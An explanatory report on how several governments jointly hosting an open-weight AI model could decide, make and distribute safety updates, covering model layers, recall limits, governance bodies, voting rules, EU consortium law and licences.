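# Who decides safety updates for an open AI model hosted by several governments

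## What a jointly hosted open model is and what can be changed in it

A jointly hosted open model is an AI model that several governments run on their own computers and that anyone else may download and run. Governments can use it instead of renting access from a few companies, and can share a training cost that few countries could afford alone. If a researcher finds that the model produces dangerous instructions or repeats private data, no owner can order a fix for every copy, forbid a use or recall the copies. Somebody still has to decide what the fix should be, make it, test it and get the others to install it. As of December 2026, no model shared among governments has gone through a contested safety update from start to finish. The closest precedent is open-source software, whose contributors have long maintained shared code without a single owner.

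The governments share a file containing the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. A language model uses its weights to predict the next fragment of text from its input, and repeats this until it has a reply. The weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy can run the model and change it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developers also publish the training data and code.

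A host is a government or public body that runs the shared model on computers it controls and serves it to users. A steward, where one exists, maintains the official version on behalf of all the hosts. A derivative is a version of the model that someone has fine-tuned (trained further, usually on a much smaller set of examples) or altered in some other way. A safety update is any change meant to reduce harm, whether to the weights or to the software and instructions around them.

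In an invented example, governments A, B, C, D and E host the same model, which has 70 billion weights, or parameters. A answers 40 per cent of their combined requests, B 25, C 15, D 12 and E 8. Each government runs its own machines under its own law. If A finds a flaw on Monday and repairs its own service that evening, the other four still use the flawed version to answer 60 per cent of requests on Tuesday.

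### The nearest real cases

Apertus, the Swiss public model, is the closest model in everyday use to a jointly hosted one. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in September 2025, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026 and added image and audio input; version 2.0 is due in 2027. Several organisations already run it independently of one another. At the July release, CSCS (2026) reported that it was launching a service for Swiss academics, that the Canton of Ticino was using Apertus to translate sensitive documents in-house, and that the Basel news outlet Bajour was running a copy in its newsroom. The Ticino deployment is run by a government, but a cantonal one, and its purpose is narrow.

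The main access point abroad is the Public AI Inference Utility, which Hugging Face (2025), the platform that distributes the Apertus weights, describes as a nonprofit, open-source project. Inference means running a trained model to get answers. According to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025), the organisation allocated over 115,000 GPU-hours to Apertus for September 2025, across 20 clusters in five or more countries. A GPU-hour is one hour on one of the processors that do a model's arithmetic. The allocation equals about 160 processors running day and night for the month, or an average of eight per cluster, which is a modest service. This was capacity set aside, so actual use may have been lower. The partners that supplied the capacity included Amazon Web Services, AI Singapore, CSCS and Australia's National Computational Infrastructure.

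Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) describes a single service, which Public AI operates on hardware lent by the partners on that list. The service has one web interface, one kind of serving software, and a load balancer that routes each request without regard to which country's cluster will answer it. Public AI can therefore presumably replace the model for all its own users at once, though it keeps separate national system prompts (standing instructions placed before every conversation) for Switzerland and Singapore. The Swiss institutions decide what goes into the next version of the model, and neither Public AI nor the Swiss team describes any vote for the foreign partners on how it is made.

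Project Tapestry, by contrast, starts with joint training. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April 2026. Its *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, from a planning meeting in Paris that May, describes one shared base model and many "sovereign nodes". Each node receives the base and trains it further on its own data, which never leaves the node. It can then send the resulting weight changes back to the core, which reviews them, combines them into a new base and distributes it. The cycle then repeats.

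In the simplest version of such a scheme, the new base is the old base plus a weighted average of the nodes' changes. Dean Wampler, who co-leads the architecture, argued in Paris that averaging would not be enough. Wampler discussed a versioned history of contributions, the ability to roll back a single one, and review rights like those of software maintainers, who can accept changes into an official version. Rolling back a bad contribution by subtracting it three rounds later does not restore the model that would have existed without it, because the nodes computed their later changes on a base that already contained it.

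The plan also allows each participant to keep its own derivative and do its safety work there. In *Project Tapestry* (2026), its event page for the project, the AI Alliance promises that a participant's alignment choices "never leak into the shared global base". That protects India and Vietnam from each other's preferences. It also means that if an Indian team trains its derivative to refuse a dangerous request, the Vietnamese derivative is no safer unless someone makes the same change in the base or repeats the work on the Vietnamese derivative.

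Governments back some of the participants in *Project Tapestry*, but most participants are universities, companies and nonprofits. The AI Alliance's project page lists as members BharatGen (India's publicly funded model-building effort), Monash University in Australia, Stony Brook University and the companies Flower Labs and Aitomatic. OpenMined, Common Crawl and the mobile operators' association GSMA are joining for the current phase. In June 2026 the AI Alliance published a supportive statement from the Indian government's principal scientific adviser and reported that Vietnam's National Innovation Center was engaged. At the launch, the AI Alliance said that a planned board of representatives from "major contributing organizations" would govern the project and that its own nonprofit arm would host the platform and the models. The initial governance and the legal entity still had to be set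 up in the phase that began in September 2026.

The technical side has moved faster. On 1 September 2026 the project reported its first result, from four sites in India, Australia and the United States that trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights. With total training held constant, merging the weights half as often made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished training on its data first and incorporated only a couple of its partner's updates. Any group of governments with unequal budgets should expect a similar imbalance.

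The roadmap calls for a small base model, trained from scratch, by the end of 2026, early government and industry uses in the first half of 2027, and a frontier-scale attempt from summer 2027 if computing power, data and money allow. Until then, the project plans to build on an outside developer's model. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical site assigns one work group to adopt an initial open-weight base and plan the move to one the consortium owns. Early Tapestry models may therefore carry flaws that the outside developer introduced.

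Governments have voting rights in ALT-EDIC, the European Union's language-technology consortium, whose legal form lets member states run and fund a joint body. In *The Alliance for Language Technology EDIC*, a European Commission presentation from March 2026, Gelin lists 18 members (17 countries and the Belgian region of Flanders) and offers Romania voting rights for under 400,000 lei a year. But ALT-EDIC does not own a finished model that its members jointly serve. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM* page lists it as one of many participants in OpenEuroLLM, a project coordinated by Charles University in Prague to build open models for all the EU's official languages. The project has €20.65 million in EU funding.

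That project is also at an early stage. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) reports the release of small reference models with 2 billion parameters, useful mainly for comparing languages and training methods. An 8-billion-parameter model was due "by next summer", with a larger one to follow. The partners have secured over 10 million GPU-hours on four public supercomputers, according to OpenEuroLLM (2025), but said in March 2026 that they would need more. If the larger model is released and several member states serve it, Europe would have something close to the five-host example, but would still have to settle whether ALT-EDIC, the university-led project or each state decides on a fix.

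### The layers of a running model

Before a user types a question into a government's chatbot, the serving software, a program such as vLLM, has already loaded the model's weights into the processors' memory. It may also have loaded an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. When the question arrives, the software places the host's system prompt in front of it. A filter, which is a separate program and often a small model itself, may inspect the question and block it. The model then produces its reply, which another filter may inspect before the user sees it. A safety update can go in at any of these points.

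| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | Does the change reach copies already downloaded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The steward or developer, for the official version; any holder, for their own copy | Days to months to make, hours to install | Only if the holder fetches the new file |
| Adapter | Anyone with the weights and some training hardware | Hours to days to make, minutes to load | Only if the holder fetches and loads it |
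| Filter | Each host, for its own service | Hours to days | No; a holder must add one, and can remove it |
| System prompt | Each host, for its own service | Minutes | No |
| Serving software | Its developers write the patch; each operator installs it | Hours to days | Only if the operator upgrades |

The times are order-of-magnitude estimates that leave out careful testing and any argument among the hosts, which could easily take longer than the engineering.

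Weights are the slowest layer to change and the only one that every user of the model necessarily has. At two bytes per parameter, the usual precision, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes. Nearly eleven months passed between Apertus versions 1.0 and 1.5, during which the larger model was trained on another 2 trillion tokens. A narrow safety fix needs far less training. On the model's documentation page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the developers commit to releasing new weights at least twice a year, mainly to honour requests to delete personal data. They "strongly advise" users to download the new weights every six months, but they cannot require it. Version 1.5 also has a new address on Hugging Face, so a program set up to load version 1.0 by name will keep loading it.

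An adapter needs fewer resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged. Suppose one of the model's tables of weights, W, has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. A common type of adapter adds the product of two thin tables, B (8,192 by 16) and A (16 by 8,192), so that the model computes with W + BA. The two thin tables hold about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the original. A host can send them to the others in seconds and remove them just as quickly if they cause problems. But BA is fitted to one particular W. If the steward later issues new weights, the old adapter may still load without an error and make the model behave in ways nobody has tested.

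The host has full control over filters and system prompts, so they are the obvious first response to an emergency. Government C can block a class of requests on its own service the same day without asking A or B. But filters and system prompts don't change what the model can produce, and a person with a downloaded copy can run it without them. The Swiss team supplies no output filter with Apertus 1.5, so a host that wants one has to find or build it.

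Discussions of model safety often leave out serving software, though a flaw there can expose users' conversations however well the model behaves. The people who maintain this software are often not the people who maintain the model, but the two jobs can overlap, as they did with Apertus 1.5. When the model was released, the standard versions of vLLM and Transformers, another common program for running models, did not yet support it, so the Swiss team asked users to run modified versions in the meantime. The installation command for Transformers specifies one exact revision of the code, so a host that follows it exactly does not receive security patches made to the main project. The Swiss team has to add each patch to its modified version, and the host then has to install a newer revision.

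Derivatives complicate every row of the table. Swissinfo quotes Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, as saying he knows of more than a hundred derivatives of the model, including a version of Singapore's SEA-LION. Public bodies also make derivatives of company models. Slator reported that in July 2026 the European Commission's translation department released a language model built on the open model Mixtral. Correcting the original model does not correct its derivatives. Their makers have to repeat their fine-tuning on the corrected model, or work out how to apply the correction to weights that have since changed.

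Changing a layer may also fail to change what the model does. In an experiment reported in Tapestry's September results, further training on culturally grounded material shifted the model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly shift its behaviour in open-ended use. Safety training may well have different effects, but a host that checked its update only by asking the model about its principles would still risk missing that the model's behaviour had not changed.

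### Why nobody can recall the copies

A company that serves a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers only send text and get text back. To fix a flaw, the company loads corrected weights or a new filter onto its servers and directs traffic there. Every customer gets the fix with their next request, without agreeing to it or doing anything.

The same arrangement lets someone switch the model off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and access returned only on 1 July, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing ..." (Lawfare, October 2026). The AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*, an account of an event in New York that month, reports that one speaker cited the suspension of access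 to Anthropic's model Fable as a reason for public institutions to own their infrastructure. Christopher Nguyễn, Tapestry's chief architect, had made the general point in Paris: "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you". For a government, then, a large part of an open model's appeal is that nobody can recall it. A steward able to force a safety fix onto B's servers could also force a change B does not want, or take the model away.

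A publisher can't switch off weights that someone has downloaded, because the file contains numbers and has no connection to the publisher. Deleting it from Hugging Face stops new downloads from that page, but every existing copy keeps working, including copies on machines that never connect to the internet. Anyone can also upload it again somewhere else. A developer could wrap the weights in software that requires regular permission to run, but the holder controls the machine and can remove the wrapper. Fully open projects also want old versions to remain available. The Swiss team publishes intermediate stages of Apertus's training alongside the finished weights so that researchers can study them.

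Nobody knows where all the copies are. In September 2026, Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* put downloads at over four million and reported that Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The download count overstates the number of copies in use, since one organisation may download the same file many times, and the deployment count surely misses some. For version 1.5, the Swiss team asks people to share an email address and username before downloading. This gives the team a list of people to warn in an emergency, but the licence allows recipients to pass the model on, and anyone who gets it from them will not be on the list.

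How much this matters depends on who uses the private copies. Running a 70-billion-parameter model takes powerful hardware, and the Swiss instructions for the larger Apertus 1.5 spread it over four processors. Most ordinary users will therefore probably go through a host, and a fix at the hosts protects them. People who want to misuse the flawed version are the least likely to update. Smaller models are also easier to run privately. The Swiss team has released 16 compact ones under the name Apertus Mini, and a correction to the 70-billion-parameter model does not carry over to them.

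In the five-host example, suppose A and B install a fix and the other three do not. The fix then covers 65 per cent of hosted requests. If hosted requests make up half of all use of the model and private copies make up the rest, the fix covers 32.5 per cent of all use. If all five hosts installed it, it would cover 50 per cent. The one-half is a guess, because the hosts can count their own requests but no one receives usage reports from private copies.

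## Dividing the right to decide

Each of the five hosts can load any version of the model, but they share one official version. They have to agree on who may change it and on what a host can do if it opposes a change but is outvoted.

### Four places to put the decision

The simplest arrangement leaves the decision with the original developer, as with Apertus. The developer has the training data and code, and often the people who remember why they made a particular choice, so it can usually trace a flaw to its cause sooner than anyone else. But it has no obligation to the other hosts, and its funding may end or its researchers may lose interest in an old model. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that people who maintain open models mostly work on improving performance, whereas software maintainers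 typically fix bugs and add features.

Hosts can instead set up a joint steward. They split the cost, each has a say, and the steward's staff keep working on the model after the original researchers have moved on. The main weakness is delay. A steward that has to ask five governments before it acts will sometimes be held up by something unrelated to the flaw, such as an election or a budget dispute in one of the countries.

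Under a third arrangement, each host decides for itself. A government answers to its own courts and voters for what its chatbot tells people, in languages the other hosts may not read. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that countries can train a model together and deploy it separately, because training is a large fixed cost that they gain by sharing, while the cost of running the model grows with each country's use. Working separately suits running the model better than repairing it, because a repair is another fixed cost. Suppose that diagnosing, fixing and testing one flaw costs €400,000 whatever the traffic. Five hosts working separately spend €2 million, and E, with 8 per cent of requests, pays five times as much per request as A. E will probably wait and copy A's fix, if A publishes it and it works in E's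 languages.

The fourth arrangement gives urgent matters to a standing technical team, which answers afterwards to a political board with a representative from each government. The team can act at any hour, and elected governments still make the final decision. This works only if the board can reverse the team's actions, and it cannot reverse the release of new weights. A team that decides for itself what counts as urgent can also extend its own powers. The constitution of Debian, a volunteer project that has published a free operating system since the 1990s, sets a useful limit on this kind of power. The project's elected leader may make any decision that needs urgent action, but generally not one that became urgent only because people had put it off.

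Hosts can mix these arrangements by layer, with national control of system prompts and shared control of weights. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) recommends something similar, drawing on Elinor Ostrom's research into fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations. Ostrom found that the lasting ones tended to let users help change the rules, gave them cheap and quick ways to settle disputes, and, where they were part of a larger system, organised decisions at several levels. The analogy is loose, since copying a file doesn't use it up the way drawing water does. But the hosts can run short of labour to test and repair the model, so the problem of members who take without contributing still applies.

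### How software projects separate technical from political authority

In Debian, the developer who maintains a software package normally decides what goes into it. If developers cannot agree, a technical committee of up to eight people can settle the matter, and it can overrule a maintainer by three votes to one. The developers as a whole can overrule the committee by two to one. Debian's constitution does not require anyone to do any work, so when the committee stops a bad change, it cannot make anyone write a good one.

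At the Apache Software Foundation, an American nonprofit that houses several hundred open-source projects, a single qualified voter can block a change to the code by giving a technical reason, but nobody can veto a release. A release needs at least three votes in favour and more for than against. One objector can therefore stop a mistake while it is still easy to correct, but cannot hold up a finished version that everyone else wants.

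The Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS), in Tallinn, is the closest example among governments. It maintains X-Road, open-source software that public bodies and companies use to exchange data securely. According to NIIS's *Changes in the X-Road Development* (2018), Estonia launched X-Road in 2001 and gave it to Finland in 2014, and the two countries developed the core together from 2015. They founded NIIS in 2017, and it took over the code in June 2018.

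Three ministries, from Finland, Estonia and Iceland, now make up the institute's highest body, according to NIIS's *General Meeting*. They approve its strategy and budget, and a chief executive runs the institute day to day. NIIS's *X-Road Development Model* (2023) describes two committees that handle decisions about the software. A steering committee ranks the long-term plans and accepts or rejects requests for new features. A technical committee ranks the engineering tasks and rules on improvements to existing features. NIIS itself reviews contributions, fixes errors in the core and schedules releases.

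Under this structure, NIIS released a fix for a critical vulnerability in February 2019. Its *Yearbook 2019* reports that the institute's developers had found the flaw, which dated from 2015, and that version 6.20.1 fixed it. The release chart for the same month also lists patches for versions 6.18 and 6.19, presumably so that users who had not upgraded could get the same fix. The yearbook mentions no vote by the ministries, and nothing in the current development model would require one. NIIS had about four employees at the time and paid contractors for most of the programming. It spent just over €2 million that year.

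NIIS publishes new versions, but each member government kept the right to install them on its own systems. NIIS supports the latest version and the two before it, so a member can delay an upgrade for a while but eventually stops receiving fixes. A model's steward could put the same mild pressure on a host that is reluctant to update.

X-Road is in one respect an easier case than a language model, because it has a specification and an engineer can usually show that a patch restores the specified behaviour. A safety update to a model may change which questions the model answers, and two governments can disagree about that even if neither has made a technical mistake. NIIS's distinction between improving existing functions and adding new ones suggests a way to separate technical decisions from political ones. If the hosts have agreed in writing that the model should not help anyone make a nerve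 agent, blocking a trick that gets round the refusal is technical work. Making the model refuse questions about a separatist party is a political decision, even if the engineering is identical, because it changes what the hosts agreed.

Some fixes need decisions from both the team and the board. A fix that stops the model from helping with nerve agents might also make it refuse ordinary questions about farm pesticides. The team could keep the fix in place for a few days while the board decides how many of these refusals the hosts will accept.

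Other software projects have rules for passing a decision from one level to another. The governing board of NIEMOpen, which maintains a common vocabulary for exchanging data, lets its technical committees approve their own members as long as they notify the board. Power Grid Model's *Project Governance*, written for software that calculates flows in electricity networks, starts from consensus and lets a technical committee decide if consensus takes too long. Hosts running a flawed model would need to replace "too long" with a number of hours or days.

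### Who has the last word in open model projects

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects and found five kinds of organisation. In company-led projects such as Meta's Llama, users can make requests but the company decides. A single research institute, such as AI Singapore, has authority over its model, although partners and donors have informal influence.

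Volunteer projects share the work far more widely than the decisions. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, has thousands of people in its online community, but its founders make the critical decisions about training its Bielik models. A developer from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, said it values the community's input but "we are the decision makers" on its two main software libraries. The developer explained that many people used the libraries in live systems, where a careless change would break things. Hosts of a shared model would have the same reason to limit who can change it.

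BigScience, the workshop that built the open model BLOOM, tried to spread authority further. Over 1,000 volunteers from more than 250 organisations joined its working groups, but only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief scientific officer had the final decision. The EleutherAI developer thought the committees had still taken "a lot of work, a lot of time". This is one person's impression of a research project in which no member of the public was waiting for a fix, but a government that expects a committee to manage an emergency should still take it seriously.

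The study's closest example to a consortium of governments is OpenGPT-X, a project in which ten German organisations built a model, led by the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. The grant agreement assigned each partner's tasks, and joint partnership agreements of this kind typically determine who may decide what. Such agreements suit a project with an end date, but they do not by themselves provide anyone to repair the model after the grant runs out.

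A developer at the National Library of Norway told the researchers that competing organisations were willing to work through the library because it was neutral. That is a reason to keep the five hosts' steward separate from A, the largest host. But the interviews were about building and releasing models, and none of the five kinds of organisation studied has several governments sharing control. The study therefore cannot show how such a group would handle a fix that one government opposed.

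### A legal body for the steward

Governments can start with a signed agreement and no new organisation, as Estonia and Finland did. *Joint Open Source Development in Cross-Border Context* (Kivimäki, 2021) compares the work before and after NIIS took over. Until 2017 each country coordinated, managed and paid for its own share, and the code was in separate branches. From 2018 NIIS coordinated and managed the work, and the two countries shared the cost. Local branches continued alongside the common one.

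Governments can make an agreement quickly, and none of them gives up much control by signing it. But an agreement creates no legal body that can employ engineers, own a trademark or hire a testing laboratory, so one of the governments has to do each of these things in its own name. If A employs all the engineers, A can in practice decide which flaw they work on first, whatever the agreement provides.

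A nonprofit can do all of this itself. NIIS is a nonprofit association, whose members vote. A foundation usually has no members, so governments that want a say have to secure seats on its board, as some contributors to Project Tapestry presumably will. Estonia's *Non-profit Associations Act*, in the official gazette Riigi Teataja, requires an association's articles to set out how members join and leave, what rights they have and how the general meeting passes resolutions. The founders can decide most of the details, and Iceland was later able to join Estonia and Finland as a member.

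The drawback is that a nonprofit has to obey the law of the country where it is based. In October 2024 a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, removed about a dozen developers with Russian connections from the list of maintainers to comply with sanctions. The kernel's contributors around the world had no vote on the decision. When five governments choose where to base their steward, they also choose whose sanctions its staff must follow.

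Ownership also needs attention. In 2019 Estonia's Information System Authority held the registered X-Road trademark, and NIIS used it under a licence. If NIIS's members had disagreed and developed separate versions, Estonia might have been able to decide which one kept the name.

#### The EU's digital infrastructure consortium

In December 2022, the European Union created the European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal form for joint government projects. To set one up, at least three member states apply to the European Commission, which checks their draft statutes and establishes the consortium by formal decision. Once that decision takes effect, the EDIC is a legal person in every member state, so it can own property, make contracts and go to court. If the Commission refuses, the states can still form a consortium by agreement, but without the legal structure of an EDIC.

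An EDIC may own intellectual property, but it does not automatically own what its members make. Its statutes must contain rules on ownership. For a shared model, those rules would need to cover any rights in the weights, the model's name and the private test questions that the team uses to check updates. If a university in country B trains a fix on its own computers, it may own the rights to the fix unless its contract transfers them.

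An assembly of members has full decision-making power and appoints a director to carry out its decisions. Only states that contribute money or something else of value can vote. The Commission attends without a vote, but it can veto decisions about actions partly funded by centrally managed EU programmes. It could therefore block a safety retraining run funded by an EU grant, even though it doesn't host the model.

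The EDIC must publish the assembly's decisions within 15 days, which could expose a flaw that the hosts are keeping secret while they prepare a fix. That is a good reason to let the director or a technical team approve confidential repairs. The Commission also has 60 days to object to most changes to the statutes, including changes to voting rights, so members cannot count on changing their voting rule during an emergency unless the Commission waives the waiting period.

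Under the liability clause, "an EDIC shall be liable for its debts." Each member is liable for those debts only up to its own contribution, unless the statutes set a higher limit or none at all. If D has contributed €2 million and the consortium owes €30 million, D's share of the loss is at most €2 million, and creditors may go unpaid. The EU owes nothing. The clause does not mention what D might owe for running a faulty service on its own machines.

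The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/458* (2024), which set up the language-technology consortium ALT-EDIC, kept the liability cap at members' contributions and added a duty to take out insurance. To close the consortium, the assembly votes to wind it up and tells the Commission within ten days. Any assets left after debts are paid go to the members in proportion to their total contributions, or to another legal entity that continues the work. The second option is much more useful for a model, because every member already has the weights, and a trademark or a set of signing keys is hard to divide among members.

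The same terms appear in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170* (2025), for a Digital Commons consortium based in Paris, and its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2414* (2025), for IMPACTS, a consortium in Athens that works on connected public services. The decision came less than four months after the Paris group applied and almost a year after the Athens group did. Governments outside the EU can belong, as Ukraine does as a founding member of IMPACTS. The 2022 decision allows countries associated with an EU-run digital programme to join, which would leave out many possible hosts. EU member states together must always hold a majority of the votes.

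Singh and Warso (2026) argue in *DC-EDIC as an anchor for Digital Commons stewardship* that the Paris consortium should become a permanent home for shared public software. The paper is advocacy, and its figures suggest that the consortium is far from filling that role. The consortium expects about €5.3 million for its initial phase, and its planned work is mostly advice, funding support and coordination. Repairing a large language model would need a separate budget.

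An EDIC looks like the better choice for five EU governments that expect to run a model for a decade, because its legal status and the liability cap apply in all five countries. A group that includes a country such as India or Canada would probably find a nonprofit association easier. Either group could use a plain agreement for the first year, provided it names someone who can act before the new body exists.

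### What the voting rule does to good and bad changes

Suppose each of the five host governments has one vote on the board and independently backs a sound change with probability 0.8. All five back it with probability 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. Exactly four back it with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 41 per cent, so a rule requiring four of five votes passes the change 74 per cent of the time. Exactly three back it another 20 per cent of the time, so a three-of-five rule passes it 94 per cent of the time. The first two columns of figures below also give the results for a bad change that each government backs with probability 0.2.

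| Votes needed | Sound change passes, independent votes | Bad change passes, independent votes | Sound change passes, votes half correlated | Bad change passes, votes half correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 33% | 0.03% | 56% | 10.0% |
| Four of five | 74% | 0.7% | 77% | 10.3% |
| Three of five | 94% | 5.8% | 87% | 12.9% |

Unanimity blocks two out of three sound changes, which makes it a poor rule for repairs. The choice between three votes and four is closer. If 90 of 100 proposals are sound and 10 are bad, requiring a fourth vote blocks about 18 more sound ones and, on average, roughly half of one more bad one. That is worthwhile only if a bad change does at least 36 times as much harm as the loss of a sound one. A faulty filter that the hosts can remove the same afternoon will rarely do that much harm, but weights that people have downloaded and can keep for ever might.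 These numbers are invented, and real losses would probably be smaller because a government that votes no today can vote yes next month.

When a rule requires a fixed number of votes, an absent government has the same effect as one that votes no. If the rule requires three votes and only four governments answer, the chance of passing a sound change falls from 94 to 82 per cent. If it requires four votes, the chance falls from 74 to 41 per cent. The board of the Nordic Investment Bank, which eight Nordic and Baltic governments own, also requires a fixed number of votes, but an alternate from the same country can vote when a member is away. The board needs five votes, and with eight independent voters of the same quality, that rule would pass 94 per cent of sound changes and 1 per cent of bad ones.

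Government A, with 40 per cent of the traffic, may ask for 40 per cent of the votes. If votes are weighted by traffic and a simple majority decides, A wins with the support of B, C or D. Without A, a change needs the votes of B, C and D together. E's 8 per cent never affects the result, because any group that has a majority with E also has one without it. This rule passes about 90 per cent of sound changes and 10 per cent of bad ones, which is worse on both counts than giving each host one vote and requiring a majority of three. Estonia and Finland paid NIIS equal fees of €920,500 in 2019, though Finland has about four times as many people. Equal fees make equal votes easier to defend, but E might not be able to afford an equal fee.

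The figures for independent votes are also too optimistic, because governments do not judge alone and may read the same test report or rely on the same consultant. In the two right-hand columns of the table, all five governments follow one shared judgement half the time and vote independently the other half. The shared judgement is right 80 per cent of the time. A bad change then gets through about 10 per cent of the time even if all five must approve it, more than 300 times as often as when they always vote independently. If the governments always follow the same judgement, a sound change passes 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 20 per cent, whether the rule requires three votes or five.

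Political blocs have a similar effect. If D and E always vote with A, perhaps because A lends them computers, A alone decides every question under a three-of-five rule. Adding votes does not help much against shared mistakes. It would help more for at least two hosts to test an update separately, using different languages and questions, before seeing each other's results.

### Which body should decide which change

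The division below is a proposal for the five-host example. The steward employs a technical team that is always on call, and each host has one vote on the board. Each host agrees in advance to load the team's emergency measures unless it gives the others a reason for refusing. The time limits are judgement calls, and no group of governments has tested them on a model.

| Change | Decider | Time limit | Route of appeal |
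|---|---|---|---|
| A host's own filter or system prompt | That host | None, but it reports any safety flaw to the team within a day | The host's own ministers and courts |
| Security patch for the serving software | Technical team | One day after the patch passes its tests | The board, while the patch stays available |
| Return to the previous version | Technical team | Four hours | The board, within three days |
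| Emergency filter or adapter for all hosts | Technical team | One day; it lapses after 14 days unless three hosts renew it | The board, within three days |
| Permanent shared filter or adapter | Board, three of five | 14 days, after which the team's recommendation takes effect | A new vote after an outside test |
| Narrow correction to the official weights | Board, three of five | 30 days, or seven if people are exploiting the flaw; without three votes, no release | Any two hosts can demand an outside test and a second vote |
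| New base model, or a change in what the model should refuse | Board, four of five | 90 days, after which the old version or policy stands | Independent reviewers, then one more vote |
| Voting rules and membership | Board, four of five | 90 days, plus any legal waiting period | Arbitration, or the courts where the steward has its seat |
| Higher fees or liability for members | Every member that would pay more | 90 days, after which the old terms stand | None needed, since each can refuse |

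A host's own filter or prompt affects only its own service and is easy to reverse, so the host would gain nothing by asking the others before changing it. But it has to tell the team about any safety flaw it finds, because the other four hosts probably have the same flaw.

The team decides on security patches because attackers may start using a flaw within hours, and a host can reinstall the old version of the software if the new one breaks. Returning to the previous version of the model is also quick to undo, but it can bring back flaws that the newer version had fixed, so the team should list those flaws before it acts.

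An emergency filter has to be applied just as quickly, but it gives unelected engineers power over what people in five countries can ask. It expires after 14 days unless the board renews it, because officials rarely get credit for removing a safety measure and a temporary filter could otherwise stay for years. If the board doesn't renew the filter, a host can keep running it on its own service.

The board decides on permanent adapters, because the team has time to consult. If too few governments reply, the team's recommendation goes ahead, because the hosts can unload an adapter in minutes. The steward should never release new weights when too few governments reply, because it cannot recall a published file. Three votes are still the right number for a narrow correction to the weights, because the flawed weights are already public and an emergency filter protects only people who use the model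 through a host.

A new base model is rarely urgent, and the hosts will live with its faults for a year or more. A change in what the model refuses is easier to reverse, but it alters what the governments agreed to run. Both changes justify requiring a fourth vote, even if some good proposals fail as a result. Requiring unanimity would let E, or a government in an unrelated dispute with A over fishing rights, block either one.

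Changing the voting rules also takes four votes, since a bare majority could otherwise rewrite them to shut out the other two hosts. Only financial commitments require the consent of every member affected, because a parliament held liable for a debt it never approved may well withdraw its government. Repairs don't have to wait for that consent if the steward keeps an emergency reserve.

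## Setting the licence and the rules for fine-tuning

The board's votes bind the five governments. Anyone else who downloads the model is bound only by its licence, which sets out what people may do with the weights and on what conditions. Some licences require little more than credit, while others forbid certain uses or make users cover the developer's legal costs. A licence cannot repair a flawed copy, and a ban on a harmful use helps only if somebody notices the breach, has the right to sue and finds a court that will hear the case.

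### What the main licences require

Apache 2.0, a software licence from 2004, is the most common choice for open models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found it on 223 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. OpenMDW is a similarly permissive licence designed for AI models; the Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 in May. Responsible AI licences (RAILs) add a list of forbidden uses. Companies such as Meta write their own terms and keep more control. The Swiss team combined Apache 2.0 with a separate use policy.

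| Licence | Forbidden uses | Duties of anyone who passes the model on | What can end a user's rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | None | Include the licence, keep the credits, mark changed files | Suing over a patent ends the patent rights |
| OpenMDW 1.1 | None | Include the licence, keep the credits | Suing over a patent or copyright in the model ends all rights |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (Stable Diffusion) | Breaking the law, exploiting people, giving medical advice and others | Impose the same restrictions on the next user | The licensor may restrict use after a breach |
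| Llama 4 | Illegal, harmful or deceptive uses, among others | Include the licence, start a derivative's name with "Llama" | Meta may end the licence after a breach |
| Apertus 1.0 | None | Same as Apache 2.0 | Same as Apache 2.0; the use policy adds nothing |

Under Apache 2.0, a company can remove the model's refusals and publish the result, provided it marks the files it changed. OpenMDW drops that condition, so the next user may get no warning that someone has altered the model. Its advantage is that one short text covers weights, data, documentation and code. In August, Dolan (2026) submitted OpenMDW to the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The submission, *For Approval*, reported that NVIDIA had already adopted the licence for 19 models.

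Suppose D's national archive sues because the training data included its documents. Under OpenMDW's lawsuit clause, D might lose its right to use the model if the archive and the ministry that runs the chatbot belong to the same legal person. The people reviewing the licence disagreed about the clause. Dolan wrote a week later that much of the discussion was about whether a copyright lawsuit should end anyone's rights. Fontana (2026), in *For Approval*, was still discussing the tests for AI licences on 28 August.

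Use restrictions written for the general public can also restrict public services. A health ministry that ran its advice line on a model with the Stable Diffusion licence could break the licence's ban on medical advice on the first day. Governments might borrow the licence's clause that users should make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The clause sets no deadline, though, and a host that prefers the old version can argue about what is reasonable.

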